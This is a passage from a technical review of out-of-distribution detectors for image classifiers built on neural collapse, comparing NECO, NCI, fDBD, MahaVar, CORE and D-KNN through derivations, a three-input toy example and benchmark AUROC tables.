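Adding the entropy can separate the familiar toy input A from the unfamiliar inputs B and C, but this depends on $\beta$. For A, B and C, the angles are 6°, 68° and 0°, and the entropies are 0.05, 1.01 and 0.78. If all training features looked like A, up to the choice of class, $\beta$ would be about 0.44 and the EPA scores would be 0.09, 1.53 and 0.78. Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.78 would then catch both B and C. But if one training image lay only half a degree from the plane and another had an entropy of 1, $\beta$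 would be about 115. A would then score 12.0 and C would still score 0.78, so C would again appear more familiar than A.

The formula for $\beta$ is likely to give large values, because it combines the extremes of two quantities over a large sample (200,000 images in the published experiments). It also makes $\beta\,\theta(x)$ at least as large as the highest sampled entropy for every image in the sample, so the angle term dominates the score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their rule with fixed values of $\beta$ between 0 and 150 and found it competitive.

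They also tested the angle and the entropy separately on three ImageNet-1K networks and four OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 90.87% for the angle alone, 82.48% for the entropy alone and 92.71% for the two together. But on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected adversarially to fool detectors, the angle alone did slightly better than the combination (86.56% against 85.57%). Replacing $o$ with the global mean in the full score lowered the average to 90.35%, about as much as removing the entropy did.

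Zhang, Chen and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of the shifted origin is incomplete. Measured from $o$, a collapsed ID feature has length $\sqrt{r^2 + \|\mu_G - o\|^2}$ instead of $r$, and they argue that the extra length reduces its angle with the subspace. The added component, $\mu_G - o$, is orthogonal to the class-mean subspace, so it reduces the angle only if the fitted principal subspace also contains its direction. For two of their three networks they set $d = 1000$, which leaves room for exactly one direction beyond the 999 that the class means span. But the same shift usually lengthens OOD features and reduces their angles too. The geometry of collapsed ID features therefore does not by itself predict the gain of more than two points, which is an empirical result.

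Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report that a simple PCA projection of the features improves several existing detectors. This projection discards the residual, which Residual, NECO and the principal angle depend on. If detection improves without the residual, part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs must lie inside the principal subspace, where NECO fails to detect input C.

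## View 2: familiar inputs point along their predicted class's direction

Input C of the toy classifier lies in the plane of the class means, so NECO gives it the highest possible score, even though it does not point towards any one class mean. Liu and Qin (CVPR 2025) argue that a familiar input's centred feature points along the weight vector of its predicted class, and that lying in the span of the class means is not enough. Their detector, NCI (neural collapse inspired), scores inputs mainly by how closely their centred features align with that weight vector.

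The subspace view depends on NC5, an extra claim about unfamiliar inputs. Liu and Qin's description of familiar inputs follows from neural collapse itself, and their view needs a much weaker assumption about unfamiliar inputs, which is that they align less closely with their predicted class's direction than familiar inputs do. Unfamiliar inputs may lie inside or outside the class-mean subspace.

### From neural collapse to one direction per class

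Liu and Qin prove that NC1 and NC3 together determine where the training features end up. For every training example with predicted class $c$,

$$h - \mu_G \to \lambda_c\, w_c, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|}{\|w_c\|}.$$

The proof has four steps.

1. The trace of the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average squared distance between a training feature and its class mean. NC1 sends this average to zero. Squared distances cannot cancel, so $h - \mu_c \to 0$ for every training example.
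2. Adding and subtracting $\mu_G$, and dividing by the length of the centred class mean, gives
$$\frac{h - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|} \to 0.$$
3. NC3 makes the weight vector of each class parallel to its centred mean:
$$\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|} \to 0.$$
4. By the triangle inequality, the gap between $(h - \mu_G)/\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|$ and $w_c/\|w_c\|$ is at most the sum of the two gaps above, so it also goes to zero. Multiplying by $\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|$ gives the result.

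The division in step 2 assumes that the class means do not shrink towards the global mean. A network this late in training classifies its training images correctly, so the theorem can refer to the predicted class, which a detector can observe.

The proof doesn't use NC2, so the class means need not form a simplex. This helps with networks such as ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, where there are too few feature dimensions for an exact simplex. Even when the class means span the whole feature space, a feature can align more closely with one weight vector than with the others.

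The theorem covers only training images. Liu and Qin therefore hypothesise that new images of the training classes show the same tendency, and that images of unseen classes show it less because training never pushed their features towards any weight vector. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average cosine between the centred feature and the predicted class's weight vector. The cosine was consistently higher for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN's images of house numbers. By epoch 50, their detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 94.44%, against 91.27% for MSP, so the pattern is useful before collapse is complete. SVHN is a far-OOD set for this network, so a near-OOD set would be a harder test.

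### The NCI score

Let $\hat c$ be the predicted class. Liu and Qin measure proximity to its weight vector by

$$\text{pScore}(x) = \cos(w_{\hat c},\, h - \mu_G)\,\|w_{\hat c}\|.$$

They use an angle because measuring the distance to the limit point $\lambda_c w_c$ would require estimating $\lambda_c$, and that estimate is unreliable when training stops before collapse. pScore also did better than the plain cosine in their comparison on ImageNet-1K.

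Including the length of the weight vector makes the detector more lenient for classes with longer weight vectors. An input passes a threshold $\tau$ when its cosine is at least $\tau/\|w_{\hat c}\|$, so the accepted features of each class form a cone around its weight vector. With $\tau = 1.6$, a class whose weight vector has length 2 accepts angles up to 37°, and one with length 2.5 accepts angles up to 50°. A class whose weight vector is shorter than $\tau$ accepts no input. Liu and Qin justify the leniency by noting that classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions. Under exact collapse, all the weight vectors have the same length, so pScore is a constant multiple of the cosine.

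The full score adds a term for the length of the feature:

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(x) = \text{pScore}(x) + \alpha \|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ from four powers of ten between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, using images of random Gaussian noise as the validation set, so the choice requires no real OOD images.

They justify the extra term by arguing that features need enough length to spread out into a simplex, whereas nothing pushes unfamiliar features away from the origin. This argument is weaker than the one for pScore. NC2 makes the centred class means equally long but does not determine how long, so the simplex could be any size. The simplex is also centred on the global mean, while $\|h\|_1$ measures length from the origin. The tendency of unfamiliar features to be short is an empirical regularity, which Liu and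 Qin find useful on ImageNet-1K but not on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

### pScore as a logit per unit of length

A short calculation connects pScore to MaxLogit. Write $z_c(\mu_G) = w_c^\top \mu_G + b_c$ for the logit that class $c$ would receive if the feature were exactly the global mean. Since the logit is linear in the feature, this is also the average logit of class $c$ over the training data. Then

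$$w_{\hat c}^\top (h - \mu_G) = \big(w_{\hat c}^\top h + b_{\hat c}\big) - \big(w_{\hat c}^\top \mu_G + b_{\hat c}\big) = z_{\hat c}(h) - z_{\hat c}(\mu_G),$$

and dividing by the length of the centred feature gives

$$\text{pScore}(x) = \frac{z_{\hat c}(h) - z_{\hat c}(\mu_G)}{\|h - \mu_G\|}.$$

So pScore is the predicted class's logit, minus its value at the global mean, per unit of centred feature length. The bias cancels. Rearranging gives

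$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = z_{\hat c}(\mu_G) + \|h - \mu_G\| \cdot \text{pScore}(x).$$

A large MaxLogit can therefore come from a feature that points closely along its predicted class's direction or from one that is merely long. NCI measures this alignment separately, then adds the feature's length with an adjustable weight.

The formula also makes the score quick to compute. The classifier has already computed the logit, and the logit's value at the global mean is a stored constant for each class. The only other quantities needed are the length of one centred vector and, for the full score, the sum of the feature's entries. NECO also needs a projection onto the principal subspace.

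### How the class cosine contains the NECO ratio

The two views measure different parts of the same quantity. Let $v = h - \mu_G$ be the centred feature, and let the columns of $P$ be an orthonormal basis of the class-mean subspace. The unit vector $u_c$ along the centred mean of class $c$ lies in this subspace, so its inner product with $v$ depends only on the part of $v$ inside the subspace, which is $PP^\top v$. Therefore

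$$\cos(v, u_c) = \frac{(PP^\top v)^\top u_c}{\|v\|} = \frac{\|P^\top v\|}{\|v\|} \cdot \cos(PP^\top v,\, u_c).$$

The fraction on the right is the NECO ratio of the centred feature, before multiplication by MaxLogit. The other factor, which NECO leaves out, is the cosine between $u_c$ and the feature's projection onto the subspace.

Under exact collapse the classifier predicts the class with the largest cosine. For that class, the cosine inside the subspace lies between $1/(C-1)$ and 1. It is 1 when the shadow points straight at a class mean. To find the lower limit, let $a_c$ be the cosines between the shadow and the $C$ class directions, and let $m$ be the largest of them. The $a_c$ sum to zero because the $u_c$ do, and their squares sum to $C/(C-1)$, by the symmetry of the simplex. Since no cosine lies below −1 or above $m$, the product $(m - a_c)(1 + a_c)$ is never negative. Summing it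 over all classes gives

$$Cm - \frac{C}{C-1} \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Features that point directly away from one class mean reach this limit, because their cosine with every other class direction is exactly $1/(C-1)$.

The class cosine therefore never exceeds the NECO ratio. A feature with a small share in the subspace has a low class cosine, but a feature entirely inside the subspace may have a high or low one.

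The benefit of checking a feature's direction within the subspace depends on the number of classes. For a random direction in the subspace, the largest class cosine averages about 0.56 with ten classes and 0.10 with 1,000. The benefit is greatest for a classifier such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, where the class means span nearly half of the feature space. A random feature there has a NECO ratio of about 0.70, which may be hard to tell from that of a familiar input, but its largest class cosine is only about 0.07. Real unfamiliar features are not random, so this calculation suggests that detection should improve but does not estimate by how much.

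### Inputs A, B and C again

The toy classifier has its global mean at the origin, no biases and weight vectors of length 1, so pScore equals the class cosine.

| Input | NECO ratio | Cosine inside the plane | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Any threshold between 0.54 and 0.99 accepts the familiar input A and flags B and C. B scores low mainly because it lies mostly outside the plane, and C because it lies between two classes. With three classes, the cosine inside the plane cannot fall below 0.5, and C comes close to that limit because it points almost directly away from class 3.

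Multiplying NECO by MaxLogit also put C below A, but only because C's feature is shorter. If C's feature were four times as long, at (4.4, 6.8, 0), its product would be 4.4, above A's 3.78, while its pScore would still be 0.54. Centring also removes the dependence on the origin that affected NECO, since a constant offset shifts the features and the global mean equally.

The norm term can undo some of this. The entries of A sum to 4.5 and those of the lengthened C to 11.2. With $\alpha = 0.01$, A scores 1.04 and the lengthened C scores 0.66, but with $\alpha = 0.1$, they score 1.44 and 1.66, so C again appears more familiar than A.

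Two kinds of mistake remain even with the right $\alpha$. A photograph containing both a cat and a dog could produce a feature midway between two class directions, like C, although both classes are familiar. An unseen breed of dog could line up closely with the direction of a similar breed from the training set and receive a high pScore. The theorem does not rule this out, because it does not constrain unfamiliar features.

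### fDBD: distances to the decision boundaries

Before NCI, Liu and Qin (2023) studied the same geometry through the classifier's decision boundaries in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. They assume that a classifier is more decisive on familiar inputs, so changing its prediction should require a larger change to the feature. For each class $c$ other than the prediction, they define the distance as the length of the smallest change to $h$ that would make the classifier predict $c$.

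This distance has no closed formula in general, because the region of class $c$ has boundaries with every other class. Liu and Qin replace it with the distance to a single boundary, the one on which classes $\hat c$ and $c$ have equal logits:

$$\tilde D_c(x) = \frac{z_{\hat c} - z_c}{\|w_{\hat c} - w_c\|}.$$

The logit of $c$ exceeds that of $\hat c$ wherever the classifier predicts $c$. A feature must therefore cross the boundary where these two logits are equal to reach the region of $c$, so $\tilde D_c$ never overestimates the true distance. The estimate is exact for the class with the nearest boundary, since a feature moving straight to that boundary crosses no other on the way. Liu and Qin measured a relative error below 1.5%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image and the formula added no measurable time, whereas finding the distances by iterative optimisation took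 992.2 milliseconds.

Familiar features did lie further from the boundaries on average. But the distances also grew with the feature's distance from the global mean, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so an unfamiliar input far from the mean could look like a familiar one closer in. When Liu and Qin grouped features by their distance from the mean, the two kinds separated much better within each group. They therefore divide by that distance:

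$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{c \ne \hat c} \frac{\tilde D_c(x)}{\|h - \mu_G\|}.$$

Under exact collapse with equal biases, this is the class cosine in another form. NC3 makes the weight vectors parallel to the simplex directions, so $w_c = \omega u_c$ for some common length $\omega$. Equal biases make all the logits equal at the global mean if $\mu_G$ is orthogonal to the class-mean subspace, as NC4 then requires. The difference between two logits is therefore $\omega\,(u_{\hat c} - u_c)^\top v$, where $v$ is again the centred feature. Any two simplex directions are $\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart, and the $u_c$ sum to zero, so

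$$\sum_{c \ne \hat c} (u_{\hat c} - u_c)^\top v = (C-1)\,u_{\hat c}^\top v + u_{\hat c}^\top v = C\,u_{\hat c}^\top v.$$

Substituting into the score, $\omega$ cancels and

$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{C}{C-1}\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{2C}}\;\cos(v, u_{\hat c}) = \sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}}\;\cos(v, u_{\hat c}).$$

A constant factor does not change a ranking, so fDBD and pScore rank all inputs identically under these conditions. In the toy classifier the factor is 0.87, and A, B and C score 0.86, 0.25 and 0.47.

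The example also shows that averaging can hide how close an input is to a change of prediction. C is only 0.10 from the boundary with class 2 but 1.80 from the boundary with class 3, so its average distance is 0.95.

In real networks, the weight vectors differ in length and in the angles between them, and the two scores can give different results. Kim and Yoon (2026) ran both on the same networks in *MahaVar*. On two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, fDBD and pScore without the norm term differed by less than 0.2 points of average AUROC. fDBD scored 1.7 points higher on a ResNet-50 and 1.8 points lower on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

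fDBD did worse on CIFAR-10 in later tests than in its early ones. In 2023, Liu and Qin reported an average AUROC of 94.20% on four far-OOD datasets, against 90.14% for MSP and 94.15% for KNN, which scores an input by its distance to nearby training features. When they later tested fDBD on the OpenOOD network and datasets, it scored 89.36%, against 89.83% for MSP. The different test sets explain only part of the drop. Both tests include SVHN and used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.07% to 87.45%. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, fDBD still beat MSP, 86.05% to 81.55%.

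If scores of this kind depend on NC1 and NC3, they should work better on networks that have collapsed further. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this with eight measures of collapse on convolutional networks and vision transformers. The measures correlated with the ranking of detectors, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the training method, and the association persisted after controlling for performance on ID data. Scores that compare a feature with class prototypes or decision boundaries performed better as features became more collapsed and better aligned with the weight vectors. On convolutional networks, fDBD became more competitive as the OOD data moved further from the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, however, the leading detectors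 mainly used residuals or reconstruction errors, which is closer to the subspace view.

### MahaVar: the spread of distances to all classes

Kim and Yoon start from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from a class mean while giving less weight to directions in which features of one class naturally vary:

$$d_c(x) = (\hat h - \hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\hat h - \hat\mu_c).$$

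Here $\hat h$ is the feature rescaled to length 1, $\hat\mu_c$ is the mean of the rescaled training features of class $c$, and $\hat\Sigma$ is their within-class covariance. The existing detector Mahalanobis++ flags the input if the smallest of these distances is large.

Kim and Yoon sorted the distances for each input and found a further difference. A familiar input was close to one class and about equally far from all the others. An unfamiliar input had no such clear minimum, so its distances varied less. Their score adds this variation:

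$$s_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big].$$

The simplex makes it possible to calculate the spread exactly. Suppose that the features are centred before rescaling, that the distances are squared Euclidean distances, and that collapse is exact. Let $y$ be the rescaled centred feature. Its squared distance to class $c$ is $2 - 2\cos(y, u_c)$. The cosines sum to zero, so the distances average 2, and their variance is

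$$\mathrm{Var}_c[d_c] = \frac{4}{C}\sum_c \cos^2(y, u_c) = \frac{4}{C-1}\left(\frac{\|P^\top y\|}{\|y\|}\right)^2.$$

The last step uses the earlier result that NECO sums the squared cosines with all the class means. The variance is therefore the square of the NECO ratio times a constant, an identity that Kim and Yoon also prove in a slightly more general form. Writing $\cos_{\hat c}$ for the cosine with the predicted class, their score becomes

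$$s_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = 2\cos_{\hat c} - 2 + \frac{4\alpha}{C-1}\left(\frac{\|P^\top y\|}{\|y\|}\right)^2.$$

MahaVar combines the evidence behind the two views in a weighted sum. Its nearest-distance term gives the class cosine that NCI and fDBD use, and its variance term gives NECO's measure of membership in the subspace.

The toy inputs show that a high variance does not imply a single near class. The squared distances from C to the three class means are 0.91, 1.09 and 4.00, and their variance is 2.00. For A they are 0.02, 2.86 and 3.13, with a variance of 1.98. Two near classes and one distant class can produce about as much variance as one near class and two distant ones. The nearest distance separates A from C, while the variance separates B, at 0.28, from both.

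The skewness of the distances would distinguish the two patterns, since it is negative for A and positive for C. When Kim and Yoon added it to the score, the average AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose only from 88.64% to 88.72%. Under the simplex geometry, the skewness term should have a negative weight on every network, but the weight chosen by validation was positive for ResNet-50 and negative for the two transformers.

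Kim and Yoon prove that every familiar input has a higher variance than an unfamiliar input if the unfamiliar input's feature has small enough cosines with all the class means. Even with no spread within classes, which is the best case, each absolute cosine must be below $1/\sqrt{C-1}$. This limit is 0.33 for ten classes, which is easy to meet, but 0.032 for 1,000 classes. A feature in a random direction of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions would typically have a largest absolute cosine of about 0.08, so with 1,000 classes the theorem does not cover even a typical random feature.

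Their empirical check is more informative. On every network with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, they compared the average squared share of the feature inside the class-mean subspace for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The average was higher for familiar inputs in all 22 combinations of network and OOD dataset. This supports the subspace view, but the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

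### What the spread adds in practice

Kim and Yoon followed the OpenOOD protocol. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over all the near and far sets.

| Training data and network | fDBD | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.59 | 90.80 | 91.12 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.78 | 82.75 | 83.80 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 86.22 | 87.05 | 88.24 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-B | 84.44 | 88.29 | 89.49 |
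| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B | 82.90 | 87.90 | 88.20 |

The variance term improved the average in every setting, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Among the ImageNet networks, the gain was smallest on ViT-B, the only one with too few dimensions for an exact simplex. Results on some individual datasets got worse. With the CIFAR-10 network, MahaVar's AUROC on SVHN was 85.18%, compared with 90.24% for Mahalanobis++. MahaVar's average on CIFAR-10 was also lower than KNN's, which was 91.81%.

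The variance alone performed poorly, with an average AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet-1K and a worse-than-chance 48.29% on textures. This doesn't show that NECO's ratio is equally weak, because the detector measures Mahalanobis distances between uncentred features, for which the identity does not hold exactly.

Several of the paper's other experiments agree with the simplex calculation. On ResNet-50, computing the variance over only the nearest classes did not help for up to 100 classes, and most of the gain appeared only with all 1,000. This fits the calculation, because the link to the subspace share holds only for the sum over all classes. Kim and Yoon also tried replacing the variance with the sum of the distances to all classes except the nearest, and validation gave this term a weight of zero. In an exact simplex, the squared distances always add up to $2C$, so this sum adds no information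 beyond the nearest distance.

The weight $\alpha$ is less convenient to choose than NCI's. Kim and Yoon tuned it on images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1K and from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks, and both datasets also supply test images. They acknowledge that real deployments rarely have such validation data. They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest distance, which removes $\alpha$. On ResNet-50 this ratio reached 88.40%, slightly more than the tuned score, but they did not report it for the transformers.

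Theory and practice differ most on centring. The theorems assume centred features, but centring before rescaling lowered MahaVar's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 88.24% to 85.31%. It made almost no difference on Swin-B and ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the drop to ResNet's non-negative features, whose global mean has length 21.5, against 2.03 for Swin-B and 1.67 for ViT-B. They leave a full explanation to future work. Although centring lowered the full detector's AUROC on ResNet-50, it made the variance term more useful. The term raised AUROC over the nearest distance alone by 6.6 points with centring and by 1.2 points without it.

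## View 3: the class-mean subspace leaves out evidence that detection needs

Supporters of a third view argue that detectors need evidence that NECO and NCI leave out. Both scores respond to the part of a feature outside the class-mean subspace, called the residual, but only to its length. Two residuals of equal length have the same effect on either score, even if familiar images often vary in the direction of one and almost never in the direction of the other. Very short residuals have almost no effect, even when they are many times longer than those of familiar images.

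### What the predicted class's weight vector misses

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, begin with the predicted class's weight vector $w_{\hat c}$ and split the feature into a part along it and a remainder $q$:

$$h = \frac{w_{\hat c}^\top h}{\|w_{\hat c}\|^2}\, w_{\hat c} + q, \qquad w_{\hat c}^\top q = 0.$$

The remainder leaves out only a single line, so it is much larger than the residual that NECO uses and still contains most of the class-mean subspace. Yang, Kim and Bahk report that the remainders of familiar images in one class cluster around a common direction, while those of unfamiliar images assigned to that class do not. Their detector, CORE (confidence plus residual), works as follows.

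1. For each class $c$, average the remainders of its training images and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the class's signature $t_c$.
2. For a new input, compute the membership score $\cos(q, t_{\hat c})$.
3. Compute the energy score as a measure of confidence.
4. Standardise both scores by their mean and standard deviation on training images, and add them.

To test whether the signatures carry information, Yang, Kim and Bahk averaged the membership score over ID test images and subtracted its average over OOD images. The gap was 0.267 for ViT-B and 0.325 for Swin-B, both trained on ImageNet-1K, and between 0.048 and 0.086 for three convolutional networks. All the confidence intervals exclude zero. But the gap predicts detection performance poorly because it doesn't account for how widely the scores vary. ResNet-50's gap of 0.086 was a third of ViT-B's, but its membership score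 alone had a higher average AUROC (84.3% against 82.3%).

The signatures are closely related to the class means. Removing the part along $w_c$ is a linear operation, so the average remainder of correctly classified training images is what remains of their mean:

$$\bar q_c = \mu_c - \frac{w_c^\top \mu_c}{\|w_c\|^2}\, w_c.$$

The class mean is $\mu_c = \mu_G + (\mu_c - \mu_G)$. Under NC3 the centred mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$ is parallel to $w_c$, so it drops out, and $\bar q_c$ is the part of $\mu_G$ perpendicular to $w_c$. If $\mu_G$ is also orthogonal to the class-mean subspace, $\bar q_c = \mu_G$ for every class. An exactly collapsed network of this kind therefore has one signature shared by all classes, or none if its global mean is at the origin. Signatures can differ between classes only if the network departs from this geometry, for example if its weight vectors are not exactly parallel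 to the centred class means.

It also follows that $t_c$ lies in the span of $\mu_c$ and $w_c$. Yang, Kim and Bahk have therefore found that the class means contain evidence missing from the weight vectors, not that there is class structure far from the class means. Their finding is a stronger objection to NCI than to NECO.

The toy classifier shows what the membership score adds. It has no signatures because its global mean is at the origin. If the network adds 2 to the third coordinate of every feature, the signature of every class is the third axis. Inputs A, B and C then have membership scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.76, and energy scores of 3.81, 1.19 and 1.73. The membership score separates C from A but not B from A, because B's large third coordinate points in the same direction as the offset. The energy score does separate B from A.

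A long global mean can therefore make familiar and unfamiliar remainders point in similar directions. This may partly explain the small gaps in convolutional networks, since Kim and Yoon measured a global mean more than ten times as long in ResNet-50 as in ViT-B or Swin-B.

The classifier discards the remainder only when computing the predicted class's logit, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe the remainder as everything the classifier discards. For input C, the remainder contributes 1.47 to the logit of class 2, so it affects the energy score. Contrary to their suggestion, the right angle between the two parts does not make their errors independent, because perpendicular parts of a feature can grow and shrink together. On ID data, they measured correlations of 0.06 to 0.49 between the two scores. Their evidence that the scores complement each other is therefore empirical.

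That evidence is fairly strong. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over eight OOD datasets for each network. MDS++ is a Mahalanobis score on features rescaled to length 1.

| Training data and network | Energy | Membership alone | CORE | ViM | MDS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
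| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 77.4 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 89.3 |

The sum beat both of its components on every network. CORE averaged 84.9% over all five, the highest of the 17 detectors compared, though it was not the best on every network. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, reached 87.7% and 85.1% on the two CIFAR-100 networks but only 71.2% on ViT-B. With about 13 training images per class on ImageNet-1K, CORE's AUROC was within 0.8 points of its result with the full training set.

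The comparison leaves out NECO, NCI and fDBD, so it does not directly show that CORE beats detectors based on the first two views. It does include ViM, which adds the length of the residual to the energy score. Supporters of the subspace view can reply that ViM uses much of the same evidence as CORE, and on Swin-B it comes within 1.1 points of CORE. On ViT-B it falls 6.9 points behind, so the direction of the remainder appears to matter there.

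The extra evidence is less useful for detecting classes that resemble the training classes. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, adding membership to energy raised the AUROC on all six far-OOD sets but lowered it on both near-OOD sets, from 79.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 79.3% on Tiny ImageNet. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) found a similar pattern. The paper used a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix to split each feature into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that barely does. The second part separated far-OOD inputs better than the whole feature did. For near-OOD inputs, detectors that prune or rescale activations worked better on the first part alone. Swin-B is an exception. On that model, CORE improved on energy by 4.0 points on SSB-hard and 6.5 points on NINCO, both near-OOD sets.

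### Abnormal residuals that ordinary distances mask

The size of a residual can also be informative when it is small. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, studied the nearest-neighbour score KNN and found that it did poorly on some visually simple images, such as handwritten digits. Their explanation is that collapse concentrates the variance of the features in the principal subspace. Distances within that subspace then dominate the total distance and hide unusual residuals. They call this dominance semantic hegemony and measure it by a ratio of eigenvalues of the feature covariance,

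$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \le d} \lambda_i}{\sum_{i > d} \lambda_i},$$

which compares the variance inside the principal subspace with the variance outside it. A WideResNet-28-10 had a ratio of 28.27 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 490.42 when trained on CIFAR-100. This leaves 3.4% and 0.2% of the variance outside the subspace. The CIFAR-100 figure must refer to a wider subspace than the one their detector uses, which holds 95% of the variance and would give a ratio near 19.

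The masking could work as follows. Suppose that for familiar inputs the distance to the nearest neighbours is $0.20 \pm 0.05$ inside the principal subspace and $0.02 \pm 0.005$ outside it. An unfamiliar input has the same distance of 0.20 inside, but 0.10 outside. Its total distance is $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.224$, compared with 0.201 for a typical familiar input. That difference is less than half the standard deviation of the familiar distances, so KNN would usually miss the input, even though its distance outside the subspace is 16 standard deviations above the familiar mean.

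The masking depends on spread within classes inside the principal subspace, though. Such spread is a sign that collapse is incomplete, so collapse does not by itself cause the problem. Most of the variance in a collapsed network comes from the distances between class means, which do not affect how far an image lies from neighbours in its own class. Under exact collapse, every familiar feature would coincide with its class mean and have a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, so even a tiny residual would stand out.

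Peng and colleagues' remedy, D-KNN, measures the two distances separately. It rescales each feature to length 1, subtracts the training mean, and projects the result onto the principal subspace and onto its complement. It then adds the mean back to each projection, rescales both to length 1, and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature in each space. It standardises each distance using its mean and standard deviation on training data, and averages the two. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the residual distance a large weight when familiar residuals hardly vary.

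Their theorem states that the detection error of this score vanishes as the spread of scores for familiar inputs goes to zero. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs already score higher on average by a fixed gap, and the proof bounds only the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. The theorem therefore does not explain why unfamiliar inputs should have unusual residuals.

The table gives their results as AUROC in percent, averaged over seven OOD datasets for each network.

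| Training data and network | MaxLogit | fDBD | ViM | KNN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 67.6 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 82.3 | 89.8 | 73.9 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 62.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

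D-KNN improved on KNN by 0.7 to 2.2 points for every network. On ImageNet-1K, NECO reached only 75.0%. The low figures for ViM may be unreliable, because the training run or the baseline's settings evidently have a large effect on its results. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, Peng and colleagues report an AUROC of 62.1% for ViM, whereas Yang, Kim and Bahk report 84.8%.

The paper's most striking results also look less impressive beside other baselines. Peng and colleagues emphasise that, for the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, D-KNN lowered the FPR95 on MNIST digits from KNN's 31.3% to 2.3%. MaxLogit and energy scored 0.01% on the same images, so simple digits were a problem for KNN but not for detectors in general. On the DenseNet, D-KNN did worse than KNN on MNIST, with an FPR95 of 5.5% against 1.6%.

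They also report that AUROC on images with Gaussian noise rises from 79.7% with MSP to 94.9%, but KNN already reached 93.4%. These images are corrupted photographs of the training classes, so the experiment measures how well a method detects a failing camera rather than new classes.

In the noise experiment, NECO's AUROC was never more than 0.9 points above MaxLogit's on any of the seven types of corruption, and it averaged 75.4% against 74.8%. If the tested version of NECO includes the MaxLogit factor, that factor may be hiding differences in the NECO ratio. In the numerical example, relative residuals of 0.02 and 0.10 would give ratios of 0.9998 and 0.995. The ratio alone ranks these inputs correctly, but multiplying it by MaxLogit hides the half-percent difference, because the largest logit varies far more than that from image to image. The two scores differed much more on ImageNet-1K,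 where NECO was much worse on iNaturalist (69.4% against 91.0%) and much better on textures (95.7% against 86.2%).

### Unequal directions within the residual

D-KNN gives the residual its own scale, but still measures it by ordinary distance. *MaRS* (2026) reports that the residuals of familiar medical images vary very unevenly, with over 90% of their variance in fewer than a third of their principal directions. Let $u_i$ be these directions and $\lambda_i$ the variance of familiar residuals along each. The squared length of a residual counts every direction equally, whereas a Mahalanobis score divides by the variance:

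$$\|h^\perp\|^2 = \sum_i (u_i^\top h^\perp)^2, \qquad s_{\text{Mah}}(h^\perp) = \sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top h^\perp)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A small deviation along a direction in which familiar images almost never vary then counts for more than a large deviation along a common one. In the *MaRS* experiments, this score outperformed plain length, which NECO and ViM use.

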